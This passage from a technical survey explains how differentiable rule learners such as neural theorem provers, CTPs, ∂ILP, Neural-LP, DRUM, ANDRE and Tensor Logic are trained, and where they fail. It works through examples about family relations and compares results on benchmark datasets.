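They also compared the two kinds of proof and found that, at the end of training with one-condition rules, the confidence of the best rule and the score of the direct match had a correlation of -0.85. Recall stayed at 0.02 when they removed the limit of keeping only the K best matches, so that limit did not cause the low recall.

### Sending gradients to more proofs

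The repair is to spread the gradient across several proofs instead of giving it all to one. De Jong and Sha tried two ways of choosing the proofs. The first takes the two highest-scoring proofs overall. The second sorts proofs by type, such as "matches a fact directly" or "applies the two-condition rule and then matches two facts", and takes the best proof of each type. They also combined the two by taking the top two proofs of every type. In each case they summed the losses of the chosen proofs.

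| Planted rule | Original NTP | Top two overall | Best of each type | Top two of each type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 condition, one-argument predicates | 0.48 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 condition, two-argument predicates | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 2 conditions, one-argument predicates | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| 2 conditions, two-argument predicates | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 3 conditions, one-argument predicates | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

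The best proof of each type is enough for rules with one condition, as one would expect if direct matches were the main obstacle, but not for rules with two. The likely reason is that proofs of the same type also compete. All three copies of the template produce the same type of proof, and each copy can match its conditions with the wrong facts. Giving a gradient to the second-best proof of each type as well raises recall to 0.92 and ROC-AUC to 0.96 and 0.98.

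Three conditions remained hard. Taking the top three proofs of each type raised recall from 0.38 to 0.64, but this still missed more than a third of the rules, even with only five predicates, a correct template and nothing else to learn. When the data contained two planted two-condition rules instead of one, recall under the repaired method dropped from 0.92 to 0.47. Recall also fell when the planted rule held only some of the time. Real knowledge bases contain many rules, most of which have exceptions, so recall on them would probably be lower than 0.92.

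A good prediction score is therefore weak evidence that a prover has learned the right rule. A reader could have got some warning from the mean reciprocal rank, a stricter measure of prediction, which was 0.04 before the repair and 0.27 after it with two conditions and one-argument predicates. But a reader who saw only a ROC-AUC of 0.89 would not suspect that the NTP found the rule in one run out of fifty.

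Even perfect predictions would not show that a learner has found the right rule, because different rules can imply the same facts. "Everyone with a brother has a sibling" and "everyone with a brother or a sister has a sibling" give identical answers in a town where nobody has a sister. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) therefore sets separate tests for the predictions of a simplified ∂ILP-style learner and for the program it outputs.

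### Local minima since 2019

Later researchers have mostly tackled the problem by changing how the prover combines scores or arranges its vectors. Maene and De Raedt formally require that every proof can receive a gradient, and DeepSoftLog meets this requirement by treating scores as probabilities. Its spread on Countries S3 was 1.00, against 17.6 for the plain NTP, which suggests that it depends much less on a lucky initialization. However, exact inference often takes too much computation, and a common approximation keeps only the k best proofs. Maene and De Raedt point out that this can bring the local minima back, because a correct proof that starts outside the best k receives no gradient.

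Maene and Tsamoura (2025), in *Embeddings as Probabilistic Equivalence*, replace soft unification itself. Their system learns a probability distribution over ways of sorting symbols into groups with the same meaning. If a is grouped with c and c with b, then a must also be grouped with b, a property that soft unification does not guarantee. They report results up to 42% higher than those of the NTP and three of its descendants, including DeepSoftLog.

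*Improving Soft Unification with Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods* (Cui, Peng and colleagues, 2025) extends the original idea of borrowing from link prediction. It still describes training NTPs as a "significant challenge", which it attributes to sparse gradients and a complicated loss. It uses link prediction models to give the NTP's vectors a better structure, which improves accuracy. The method can also replace parts of the prover with link prediction operations, which makes evaluation on one large dataset over 1,000 times faster with a mild loss of accuracy.

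Learners that chain forwards have similar difficulties. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (Mejri, 2026) describes a differentiable network for rules without variables. It proves that, for every program of such rules, some parameter settings make the network derive exactly the right conclusions, provided it runs for neither too few nor too many steps. With those settings, the network made no errors on 2,000 test cases. But Mejri constructs the settings from a known program, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find them. *ANDRE* (2026), another differentiable rule learner, uses the cruder remedy of restarting training several times at each stage and keeping the most effective rule.

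## Deciding which rules to try during a proof

The family knowledge base with three facts and one rule allows only one ordinary proof that Rick is Morty's grandparent, but an NTP finds twelve. At a starting depth of 1, it finds only the three direct matches to facts. A depth of 2 adds nine proofs that use the rule. Adding a second chain rule raises the total to 21, and increasing the depth to 3, which allows one rule to be used inside the other, raises it to 129.

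With F facts and R chain rules, there are F + R × F² proofs at depth 2. Rocktäschel and Riedel trained on 80% of the 10,686 facts in Kinship, with 20 chain rules and 40 single-condition rules. That comes to about 1.46 billion proofs per query. Keeping only the 10 best matches for the first condition of each chain rule would leave about 2 million, but the prover would still have to compare that condition with every fact to find those 10.

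Exact search can also become unmanageably large. According to *High Quality Embeddings for Horn Logic Reasoning* (2026), a few thousand statements can lead to a search of millions of nodes, and a network trained to pick promising branches can sometimes cut the search tenfold or more. In ordinary logic, such guidance is fairly safe because any proof it leads to is valid. In an NTP, however, the answer is the best proof's score, so skipping a branch can change the answer.

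### Keeping the nearest facts and rules

The first remedy was to look up good matches instead of computing all of them. Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues observed in *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* (2018) that the best fact for a goal is the one with the nearest vectors, and that fast algorithms for finding nearest vectors already exist. Their prover retrieves the k nearest facts for each goal and ignores the rest. This saved enough memory to train on 112,581 facts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, although speed improved less.

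*Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to rules, in a model called a greedy NTP. Among the rules that share a template, the model tries only those whose heads are nearest to the goal. It can also build each unknown predicate as a weighted average of known ones, which leaves fewer parameters to learn when there are few predicates.

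The drawback is that the nearest fact may not lead to a good proof. Suppose Abe has a second son, Herb. The facts fatherOf(abe, homer) and fatherOf(abe, herb) both match the condition fatherOf(abe, Z) perfectly, so a prover with k = 1 has to drop one of them. If it drops Homer, it can only show that Abe is Bart's grandfather by treating two different people as the same. If Herb's vector lies 1.0 from everyone else's, the proof's score falls from 0.61 to 0.37.

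The search also ranks facts a little differently from the NTP. The NTP scores a match by the largest distance in any one position, while the 2019 version searches by Euclidean distance over the whole fact. For example, a fact that is 0.5 away in all three positions scores better in the NTP than one that is 0.7 away in a single position and exact in the others, but the search ranks it lower because its overall distance is 0.87 rather than 0.7. Keeping several neighbours makes both problems less likely.

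De Jong and Sha found that limiting fact matches did little harm. With their repaired training method, recall was 0.92 when the prover kept 10 matches and 0.88 when it kept them all. However, they tested rules such as p(X) :- q(X), r(X), which have no linking variable like Z. Their test therefore avoided the main danger in a chain rule, which is that the fact chosen for the first condition can leave the second without a good match.

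The 2019 paper reports that a faulty evaluation function inflated the 2017 results, so comparisons with the original NTP need some care. The corrected mean reciprocal ranks for the plain NTP are 0.35 on Kinship (previously 0.60), 0.61 on Nations (previously 0.75), and 0.80 on UMLS (previously 0.88). The paper gives no corrected figures for NTPλ, whose 2017 scores on these datasets are probably too high as well.

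Greedy NTPs beat the corrected scores on all three. They only approximate the full search, so the improvement presumably comes from better training or tuning rather than from the pruning.

The greedy NTP also made larger datasets practical, such as FB122, a set of 91,638 facts from the Freebase knowledge base. On test facts that follow from known logical rules, it had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.977 without being given the rules, against 0.887 for ComplEx. On the remaining test facts, where learning rules should help less, it was slightly behind, at 0.313 against 0.329.

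The WordNet results are less impressive. On WN18, the greedy NTP scored 0.942, level with ComplEx, but WN18 contains pairs of inverse relations such as has_part and part_of, so swapping two arguments answers many queries. On WN18RR, which leaves out the inverses, it scored 0.434, below ComplEx at 0.440 and Neural-LP, another differentiable rule learner, at 0.463.

A person can still read the winning proof. For example, the greedy NTP proves that the Congo is part of Africa by reversing the fact that Africa has the Congo as a part. But the printed proof doesn't show whether the prover discarded a better one. The rules can also be strange. The 2018 prover gave a confidence of 0.998 to the rule that X has Y as a part if Y is similar to X.

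### Generating rules from the goal

A greedy NTP still stores a list of rules and searches it. In 2020 Minervini and colleagues replaced the list with a module called "select", which generates a few rules for each goal. They called the result a conditional theorem prover (CTP). If g is the vector of the goal's predicate, a module for chain rules produces

```
f1(g)(X, Y) :- f2(g)(X, Z), f3(g)(Z, Y).
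```

Each function outputs a vector that serves as a predicate. The three versions of the CTP compute these vectors differently:

```
linear:      fi(g) = Wi·g + b
attention:   fi(g) = ai·E        ai = softmax(Wi·g)
memory:      fi(g) = a·Mi        a  = softmax(W·g)
```

The index i runs over the head and the two conditions. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Training adjusts the matrices W, Wi and Mi, the vector b, and the predicate vectors in E.

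The linear version can output any vector, even one far from every known predicate. The attention version outputs a weighted average of the known predicates' vectors, which are the rows of E. If the vectors for fatherOf and motherOf are 2.0 apart and have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the output is 0.2 from fatherOf, which gives a similarity of 0.82.

The memory version stores n rules. Row 5 of M1 holds the head of the fifth rule, and the fifth rows of M2 and M3 hold its conditions. The module applies the same weights a to all three matrices, so it outputs the fifth rule if nearly all the weight is on row 5.

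Minervini and colleagues added this version because the other two are hard to inspect. An original NTP has a list of rule vectors that a person can decode one by one, but the linear and attention versions have only matrices that generate a rule from a goal. To read their rules, a person has to feed in each known predicate and decode the output. This may still miss some rules, because the conditions in a generated rule become new goals, and their vectors may not match any known predicate.

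The memory version restores a finite list of rules, but the prover doesn't always use a rule from that list. For example, if the weights are split evenly between two rows, it uses a blend of the two rules.

CTPs still need the designer to fix the shape of each rule, and a module generates only one rule per goal. *Learning Proof Path Selection Policies in Neural Theorem Proving* (Morris, Minervini and Blunsom, 2022) gives the example of proving that Y is X's sister, either because Y is the daughter of X's father or because Y is the sister of X's sister. One module cannot generate both rules, so the designer needs a separate module for each rule with the same head. On Nations, Minervini and colleagues generated two rules for each goal, whereas the original NTP had to try sixty.

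The table compares the methods on link prediction, using the area under the precision-recall curve for Countries and the mean reciprocal rank for the other datasets. MINERVA learns by trial and error to walk from one fact to the next until it reaches an answer.

| Task | NTP, corrected | Greedy NTP | Greedy NTP with attention | CTP | Neural-LP | MINERVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries S3 | 56.68 | 87.70 | 91.27 | 94.78 | 92.20 | 95.10 |
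| Kinship | 0.35 | 0.719 | 0.759 | 0.764 | 0.619 | 0.720 |
| Nations | 0.61 | 0.658 | 0.645 | 0.709 | – | – |
| UMLS | 0.80 | 0.841 | 0.857 | 0.852 | 0.778 | 0.825 |

The CTP is clearly more accurate than Neural-LP on Kinship and UMLS. It substantially outperforms the better greedy NTP only on Nations, and is slightly less accurate than it on UMLS. Generating rules therefore involves far fewer rules, with little or no loss of accuracy on these datasets.

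Some of the printed rules are hard to accept as written. For Countries, the 2020 paper lists `neighborOf(X, Y) :- neighborOf(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y)`, which implies that France is a neighbour of Europe. The task needs `locatedIn` in the head. The printed rule may be a mistake in the paper, or the prover may have been matching `locatedIn` approximately with `neighborOf`.

The training curves show a larger difference between the two methods. On puzzles about family relations, all three versions of the CTP reached nearly perfect training accuracy in under 300 iterations. A greedy NTP with 32 rules never did, even after careful tuning and with 5 to 11 rules allowed per goal. Minervini and colleagues suggest that the hard cut-off causes this. A rule that starts outside a goal's shortlist gets no gradient from that goal, whereas a CTP module takes part in every proof search and can change what it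 generates.

### Learning which proofs to follow

CTPs need a lot of computation when proofs are deep. If there are n modules, each generating a rule with m conditions, every goal leads to nm new ones. Morris and colleagues show that the computation therefore grows as (nm)^d, where d is the depth. Five modules that generate rules with two conditions each produce 100,000 goals at depth 5, and the prover has to compare each one with the known facts. Their longest evaluation, on puzzles that require ten family links, took 16.7 hours.

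Using fewer modules or less depth saves time but reduces accuracy. On those puzzles, average accuracy was 43% with one module and 78% with eight. With five modules, it was 16% at depth 1 and 76% at depth 5.

Morris and colleagues instead trained all the modules, then trained a small network to choose k of them for each goal. The network gives each module a probability, which the prover uses to sample modules. The reward for choosing a module is the score of the best proof that uses it, and training makes choices with high rewards more likely. Choosing three modules out of five reduces the 100,000 goals to 7,776.

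The experiments covered four settings, training five or eight modules and choosing two or three of them. Choosing three of five was the only setting that improved on a CTP trained with the smaller number of modules from the start. It was more accurate on eight of nine sets of puzzles, but the difference was statistically significant on only three. On the ten-link puzzles, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 69.7%, which could easily be chance.

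The network had clearly learned something, since choosing three of the five modules at random gave about 30% on the same puzzles. Leaving out any module seems to lower accuracy because modules trained together learn different rules. Choosing three of eight was also much slower in practice than running a three-module CTP, though faster than running all eight.

This remedy makes a printed list of rules less informative, because the prover may never try a learned rule on a particular goal, and the network that selects the rules has no readable rules itself.

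### Provers since 2024

Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues (2025), in *DeepProofLog*, also train a network to guide backward chaining, but they return to exact unification. Their system uses rules supplied in advance. At each step it lists the possible next goals and assigns each a probability based on how well that goal's vector fits the current goal's vector. The probability of a proof is the product of its steps' probabilities, and a query's score is the sum of its proofs' probabilities. On large knowledge bases the system learns from sampled proofs, with a reward of 1 for proving a true query and -1 for proving a false one. It can also abandon a proof early, which is useful when the query is false.

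This greatly reduces the search. On the test set of Family, a knowledge base of family relations, DeepProofLog evaluated 12,334 rule instances. The approximate methods from *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (2025) generated 45,466 at depth 2 and 181,095 at depth 3. DeepSoftLog could not handle Family or WN18RR.

The gain in accuracy is smaller. DeepProofLog starts from the scores of RotatE, a link prediction model that doesn't use rules, and learns an adjustment to them. The adjustment raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.968 to 0.986 on Family, but only from 0.833 to 0.834 on WN18RR. Jiao and colleagues call their system fully interpretable because each prediction comes with a proof, but the proof doesn't explain RotatE's scores, which provide almost all of the accuracy on WN18RR.

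*Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* suggests reducing computation by stopping at a shallow depth and letting a neural network score any facts still unproved, although the explanation then ends in a prediction instead of a known fact.

Even the larger datasets in this line of work contain only around 100,000 facts. Minervini and colleagues noted in 2019 that Freebase as a whole has more than 637 million, and no differentiable backward chainer described here works near that scale.

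Some uses may not need such scale. In *AGEL-Comp*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) use an NTP to check a language model's plans, though they acknowledge that NTPs are computationally intensive. They write that the prover gives a "provable guarantee" that a plan is valid according to the agent's learned model of the world. That claim seems too strong for a prover that relies on soft unification.

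## Differentiable learners that reason forwards or count paths

The provers described so far start from a question and search for a proof. Other differentiable rule learners start from the known facts, or replace the search with a few matrix multiplications. Most of them treat predicates as fixed symbols, as Prolog does, instead of using soft unification, and train only the choice of rules. This prevents them from linking grandpaOf with grandfatherOf, but also from taking the NTP's shortcut of matching related predicates directly.

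### How ∂ILP turns templates into weights

∂ILP, the system of Evans and Grefenstette, begins by generating every rule that its templates allow. Suppose the task is to learn "ancestor" from facts about parents, and the first template allows only background predicates and no extra variables. The possible conditions are parent(X, X), parent(X, Y), parent(Y, X) and parent(Y, Y). Every rule in ∂ILP has exactly two conditions, which may be identical, so there are ten possible bodies. Two of these leave out X or Y, but both variables are in the head and so must appear in the body. That leaves eight rules.

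The second template allows an extra variable Z and requires at least one condition to use a learned predicate, which here can only be "ancestor" itself. That gives 18 possible conditions and 171 bodies. After ∂ILP removes the bodies that don't mention "ancestor", repeat the head, or leave out X or Y, 58 rules remain.

∂ILP defines each predicate by one rule from each template, which gives the 464 candidate programs mentioned earlier, each a pair of rules. (Longer rules and longer definitions are still possible, because invented predicates can break them into pieces.) Each pair has a trainable weight W, and a softmax converts the weights into shares that add up to 1:

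```
share of a pair = exp(W of that pair) / sum of exp(W) over all pairs
```

Weighting the rules separately would take far fewer weights, only 8 + 58 = 66. Evans and Grefenstette tried this first and reluctantly gave it up because the smaller model could not escape local minima on harder tasks.

### A step of soft inference

∂ILP stores a value between 0 and 1 for every possible fact. Background facts start at 1 and everything else starts at 0. Each step of forward chaining then updates all the values at once:

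```
one rule:        max over Z of (condition 1 × condition 2)
a pair of rules: max of the two rules
all pairs:       new  = sum of (share × value from that pair)
update:          next = old + new - old × new
```

Suppose the facts are parent(rick, beth) and parent(beth, morty), and training has already moved nearly all the weight to two pairs. Both contain the correct recursive rule, but the second pair has its other rule backwards:

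```
both pairs:         ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), ancestor(Z, Y).
pair 1, share 0.7:  ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).
pair 2, share 0.3:  ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(Y, X).
```

In the first step, the recursive rule derives nothing because no ancestors are known yet. Pair 1 gives ancestor(rick, beth) a value of 1 and pair 2 gives it 0, so the blend is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.7 for ancestor(beth, morty) and 0.3 for the false statement ancestor(beth, rick).

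In the second step, the recursive rule derives ancestor(rick, morty) through Beth. It multiplies parent(rick, beth) by ancestor(beth, morty), which gives 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. Since both pairs contain this rule, ancestor(rick, morty) rises to 0.7.

| Statement | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ancestor(rick, beth), true | 0 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| ancestor(rick, morty), true | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| ancestor(beth, rick), false | 0 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

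In the last row, only 30% of the weight supports the backwards rule, but its conclusion reaches 0.51 after two steps and would reach 0.66 after three. The value rises because the update formula counts each step as new evidence, even though each step applies the same rule to the same fact. Evans and Grefenstette interpret these values as probabilities, which seems hard to justify while the weight is still spread across several pairs. Once a single pair has all the weight, every value is 0 or 1 and the problem disappears.

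Training compares the final values with the labels, using the same logarithmic loss as the NTP. Here the loss is -log(1 - 0.51) = 0.71 for the false statement and -log(0.70) = 0.36 for the true one about Rick and Morty. Both errors shift weight towards pair 1. Each pair's gradient depends on its share times the difference between its answer and the blend, so a single example can adjust the weights of all 464 pairs. But a correct pair whose share has fallen close to zero will recover very slowly.

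The choice of operations matters a lot. Evans and Grefenstette ran each version of ∂ILP from 200 random starts and counted the runs that generalised correctly to new data. In the table, "Fizz" is the task of recognising multiples of 3, and "Buzz" multiples of 5.

| Task | Standard ∂ILP | Minimum instead of product in a rule | Maximum in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | 96.5% | 61.0% | 96.5% |
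| Even numbers, using succ2 | 48.5% | 28.0% | 20.5% |
| Fizz | 10.0% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Buzz | 14.0% | 35.0% | 5.5% |

The minimum passes a gradient to only one of the two conditions, as in the NTP, and usually makes learning less reliable. Evans and Grefenstette say that the product did consistently better, but Buzz is a clear exception.

They argue that a 10% success rate isn't a serious problem, because one can train 100 times and keep the run with the lowest training loss. If each run has a 10% chance of success, all 100 will fail only about once in 38,000 such batches. The argument depends on a low training loss indicating the right program. This is more plausible for ∂ILP, which they call "doomed to generalise", than for most networks, because its rules can't mention particular constants and so can't memorise examples one by one.

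∂ILP found a correct program for each of 20 small tasks with no errors in the data. Metagol, a discrete learner, found one for 17 and got stuck in infinite loops on the other three. This is only a rough comparison because the two systems need different kinds of template.

To print a program, ∂ILP lists every rule with a share above 0.1, a threshold that Evans and Grefenstette chose arbitrarily. In the example about Rick, this would print all three rules. In ordinary logic, that program implies with certainty that Beth is an ancestor of her own father. When training on an error-free task doesn't get stuck, it puts all the weight on one program, so the threshold makes no difference.

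### Why ∂ILP stops at two arguments

All these values take up memory. For P predicates, C constants and T steps, the number of possible facts is at most n = P × C² + 1, where the extra one is a placeholder that is always false. With a single learned predicate, the main memory cost is

```
2 × n × T × pairs  +  3 × n × C × pairs
```

The first term covers the results of each pair at each step, and the second covers the products for every choice of Z. With 2 predicates, 100 people, 3 steps and 464 pairs, the total is about 2.8 billion numbers, or 11 gigabytes at four bytes each. If the predicates had three arguments, C² would become C³ and the total would be a hundred times larger, before counting the additional rules. ∂ILP therefore accepts predicates with at most two arguments, and Evans and Grefenstette did not test it on the larger standard datasets.

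### Chain rules as matrix products

Neural-LP avoids most of this cost by learning only chain rules. Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, build on the observation that following a chain of relations is the same as multiplying matrices. Each relation becomes an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever the relation holds. For three people, the parent relation is

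```
          Rick  Beth  Morty
Rick       0     1     0
Beth       0     0     1
Morty      0     0     0
```

The first row means that Rick is a parent of Beth. To test whether Rick is a grandparent of Morty, multiply the matrix by itself and look at Rick's row and Morty's column:

```
0×0 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 1
```

The three terms try Rick, Beth and Morty in turn as the person in the middle. Only Beth works, so there is one path. If two of Rick's children were both parents of Morty, the entry would be 2, because the product counts paths. (Ordinary logic only asks whether a path exists, and this difference can make the extracted rules unfaithful.)

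Neural-LP has to learn which relations to multiply. At each step, it mixes all the matrices using attention weights, which a softmax makes positive and forces to add up to 1. Suppose there is a second relation, child, which is parent reversed. If the first step is 0.9 parent and 0.1 child, and the second is 0.8 parent and 0.2 child, the product of the two mixtures is

```
          Rick  Beth  Morty
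Rick      0.18  0     0.72
Beth      0     0.26  0
Morty     0.02  0     0.08
```

Rick's score as Morty's grandparent is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Multiplying out the weights also gives a confidence for each possible rule:

```
0.72  grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
0.18  grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), child(Z, Y).
0.08  grandparent(X, Y) :- child(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
0.02  grandparent(X, Y) :- child(X, Z), child(Z, Y).
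```

Neural-LP gets the 0.26 in the middle of the table by adding the contributions of two bad rules. One lets Beth reach herself by going down to Morty and back (0.18), and the other by going up to Rick and back (0.08).

In practice, the system avoids computing the whole table by representing Rick as the row (1, 0, 0) and multiplying it by the first mixture and then by the second, which gives a score for every possible answer. An LSTM takes the name of the target relation as input and produces the attention weights for each step. To allow for rules of different lengths, a second set of weights lets each step start from any earlier result, and the final answer is a weighted average of all the results. To print the rules, Yang and colleagues follow these calculations and track the number in front of each chain of matrices, as in the list above.

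This factoring saves many parameters. UMLS has 46 relations, which give 97,336 possible chains of length three, but three steps with 46 weights each need only 138 parameters.

Neural-LP is also simpler to train than the NTP, because it maximises the logarithm of the score of each correct answer without inventing false facts. Yang and colleagues set aside some of the known facts as training questions and build the matrices from the rest, so the system can't simply look up the answers.

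### When one product mixes up two rules

The factoring has a cost. Suppose the target is "sibling", and two rules are correct:

```
sibling(X, Y) :- child(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
sibling(X, Y) :- sibling(X, Z), sibling(Z, Y).
```

To learn both "child, then parent" and "sibling, then sibling" as rules for siblings, the model has to put weight on child and sibling in the first step, and on parent and sibling in the second. (Both rules make people their own siblings, which doesn't matter here.) If every weight is 0.5, each correct rule has a confidence of 0.25. But "child, then sibling", which describes a niece or nephew, and "sibling, then parent", which describes an aunt or uncle, get the same confidence.

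Changing the weights can't fix this, because the confidences of the two wrong rules always have the same product as those of the two right ones. At least one wrong rule must therefore have at least as much confidence as the weaker right one. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019), in *DRUM*, prove a general version of this result and say it applies to Neural-LP's rules of maximum length. In linear algebra terms, a single product can only represent a rank-one table of confidences.

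Their system, also called DRUM, adds up several products, each with its own weights:

```
sum over j of  (mixture j,1) × (mixture j,2) × ... × (mixture j,T)
```

With two products, one can represent "child, then parent" and the other "sibling, then sibling", so neither wrong rule receives any weight. Having as many products as rules is always enough. DRUM handles shorter rules by adding a dummy relation that holds between each person and themselves, which lets a step do nothing. Bidirectional recurrent networks shared by all the target relations produce the weights.

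The printed rules improved. Sadeghian and colleagues asked two computer science students, who did not know which system had produced which list, to go down the ranked rules and stop at the first mistake. For "sister", Neural-LP got 3 rules right before its first mistake and DRUM got 10. For "father" the counts were 2 and 5, and for "uncle" both got 6. This is a very small test, but the mistakes in Neural-LP's lists are consistent with the theory. Under one of its top three rules for "son", a brother is a son, and that rule shares the "brother" condition with the best rule.

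The effect on predictions is less clear. With rules of up to three conditions, mean reciprocal rank on UMLS was 0.72 for Neural-LP, 0.77 for DRUM with one product and 0.80 for DRUM with four. So more than half of the improvement came from something other than the extra products, perhaps the two-way networks. On Kinship, DRUM with four products scored 0.61, the same as Neural-LP.

DRUM took 1.2 minutes on Kinship, while NTPλ took more than eight hours on the same machine. DRUM also works on larger datasets, such as FB15K-237, which has about 272,000 training facts. Since neither DRUM nor Neural-LP has vectors for individual people or things, their rules also apply to ones that weren't in the training data. Sadeghian and colleagues tested this on WordNet by removing every training fact that mentioned anything in the test set. DRUM still ranked the right answer in the top ten 95% of the time,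 and Neural-LP 94%. TransE, a link prediction model that needs a trained vector for each person or thing, did so 0.01% of the time.

But path counting can't express every rule. For example, happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A) isn't a path from one thing to another. Recursion doesn't really work either. "Sibling" can appear in the body of a rule about siblings, but its matrix contains only the known sibling facts, and the system never adds the ones it derives.

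### Choosing conditions instead of whole rules

Even ∂ILP's loose templates require the designer to guess something about the answer. Evans and Grefenstette tried to avoid this by testing templates in order, starting with the simplest, but this took a massive amount of computation. In *Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks* (2019), Payani and Fekri use neural logic networks, which give each possible condition its own weight instead of listing complete rules.

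Each condition has a membership weight m between 0 and 1. If x is the condition's current value, the network computes

```
and:  product of (1 - m × (1 - x))
or:   1 - product of (1 - m × x)
```

In the first formula, a condition with m = 1 contributes its own value x, and a condition with m = 0 contributes 1, which has no effect. A person can read the rule by listing the conditions whose membership weight is near 1. With 18 possible conditions, ∂ILP's limit of two per rule allows 171 combinations before any other restrictions, while 18 membership weights can represent all 262,144 subsets.

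The rest works much like ∂ILP, with repeated steps of forward chaining. After training, Payani and Fekri remove any condition they can switch off without changing the loss.

The network learned multiplication from examples using the numbers 0 to 6:

```
mul(A, B, C) :- zero(B), zero(C).
mul(A, B, C) :- mul(A, D, E), inc(D, B), add(E, A, C).
```

Here inc(D, B) means that B is D + 1, and add(E, A, C) means that E + A = C. Both mul and add have three arguments, which ∂ILP does not allow. The network also learned to sort short lists, using a rule with six conditions chosen from 176. There are about 38 billion such combinations, too many to list in practice.

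It also scaled to datasets with thousands of constants, although the results varied. On a film dataset, the area under the precision-recall curve was 1.00, falling to 0.76 without recursion. On UW-CSE, which is about who advises whom in a university department, the area was 0.51, while a rival method scored 0.91.

The designer still chooses the number of rules, variables and inference steps, so Payani and Fekri's claim that they practically remove the need for templates is a bit strong. Multiplication needed four rules, five variables and eight steps. The number of variables was already one of the two parts of ∂ILP's template. The real gain is that a rule can have any number of conditions.

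Two other projects kept templates but made them less specific. *Neuro-symbolic Hierarchical Rule Induction* (Glanois, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced one general set of templates, arranged in layers, for use across many tasks. The system fills the blanks in these templates by comparing vectors, much like the NTP. *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space* (Purgał, Cerna and Kaliszyk, 2022) extended ∂ILP with many invented predicates. Extra predicates usually hurt a discrete learner by enlarging its search, but they can help gradient descent by giving it more ways to reach a solution.

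### ANDRE's softened minimum

When a network has many possible conditions, multiplying over all of them can make a rule's value too low. Suppose a rule has two true conditions with full membership, and 16 irrelevant, false ones that each still have a membership of 0.05. Payani and Fekri's "and" gives 0.95 to the power of 16, or 0.44, so the irrelevant conditions more than halve the rule's value even though its real conditions all hold.

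*ANDRE* replaces the products with an attention mechanism. For each rule and each possible condition, a softmax turns three trainable weights into probabilities p1, p2 and p3 for including the condition, including its negation, and omitting it. If the condition's value is b, the system combines p1 × b, p2 × (1 - b) and p3 using the same formula as ∂ILP's update. The result, B, is close to 1 for an omitted condition.

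It then takes a weighted average of the B values in which low values count most, and combines the rules using an average in which high values count most:

```
and:  sum of w × B,   with w proportional to exp(-β × B)
or:   sum of w × h,   with w proportional to exp(+β × h)
```

h is the value of a whole rule, and a sigmoid pushes each result towards 0 or 1. The constant β controls how closely the new "and" approximates the minimum. For three conditions with values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a β of 10 gives 0.305, close to the minimum of 0.3. A β of 1 gives 0.59, which is closer to an ordinary average. The product would be 0.22. With a β of 10, the rule with 16 leftovers scores 0.95 instead of 0.44, so the new "and" solves that problem.

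When β is large, the average behaves like a minimum, and most of the gradient again goes to a single condition. The average can also fall when the value of a condition rises. If one condition has a value of 0.3 and the other rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the "and" falls from 0.33 to 0.31, because the larger value now gets less weight.

Several extra losses push each choice towards a clear answer, make the rules differ from one another, and require every variable in the head to appear in the body. Another discourages extra variables that appear only once. This prevents some meaningless rules, but it also penalises sensible ones, such as is_parent(X) :- parent(X, Z).

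ANDRE learned all ten classic tasks in its main comparison. For grandparent, it found four rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers, whereas ∂ILP would invent a predicate for "parent". The comparison also lists ∂ILP as failing completely on even numbers, which is puzzling because Evans and Grefenstette reported that it succeeded in 48.5% of runs on one version of that task and 100% on another.

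A more useful test replaced the attention with products and left the rest of ANDRE alone. On artificial data with uncertain inputs, average accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.76. So the attention does seem to help when the inputs are uncertain, which is the case it was designed for. (*ANDRE* also reports good results with wrong labels.)

The system has no rule templates in the usual sense, but someone first has to convert the facts into a table with a column for each possible condition. This conversion fixes the variables and how they can be arranged. The paper acknowledges that it may also lose some structure in large knowledge bases, and that the system may struggle with deeply nested rules.

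### Tensor Logic

Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, proposes a programming language in which logical rules and neural networks are the same kind of equation. A tensor is a table with any number of dimensions, so a relation with two arguments is a matrix of zeros and ones. The rule Aunt(x, z) :- Sister(x, y), Parent(y, z) becomes

```
Aunt[x, z] = step( sum over y of Sister[x, y] × Parent[y, z] )
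```

This is Neural-LP's matrix product with an added step function that turns any positive count into 1, so the result is true or false, as in ordinary logic. The same notation also covers relations with more than two arguments and rules that aren't chains. A program can run forwards, by computing each equation in turn until nothing new appears, or backwards, by treating each equation as a function that calls the others as needed.

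The programmer writes equations with unknown tensors, and gradient descent learns their values. Domingos also suggests inventing predicates by splitting a large table of data into a product of smaller ones and rounding their entries to 0 or 1. Each small table would then be a new predicate. However, the programmer still decides how the tensors share indices, which amounts to a template.

The most ambitious proposal is to reason with vectors, so that conclusions about one object can extend to similar objects, with a temperature T controlling how far they extend. Each equation passes its result x through 1 / (1 + exp(-x/T)). Domingos argues that at T = 0 the reasoning becomes purely deductive and can't hallucinate. The formula as printed doesn't achieve this, because as T approaches 0 it sends every positive input to 1, including a similarity of 0.1 between two different people. It would need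 a threshold to separate weak similarities from real matches.

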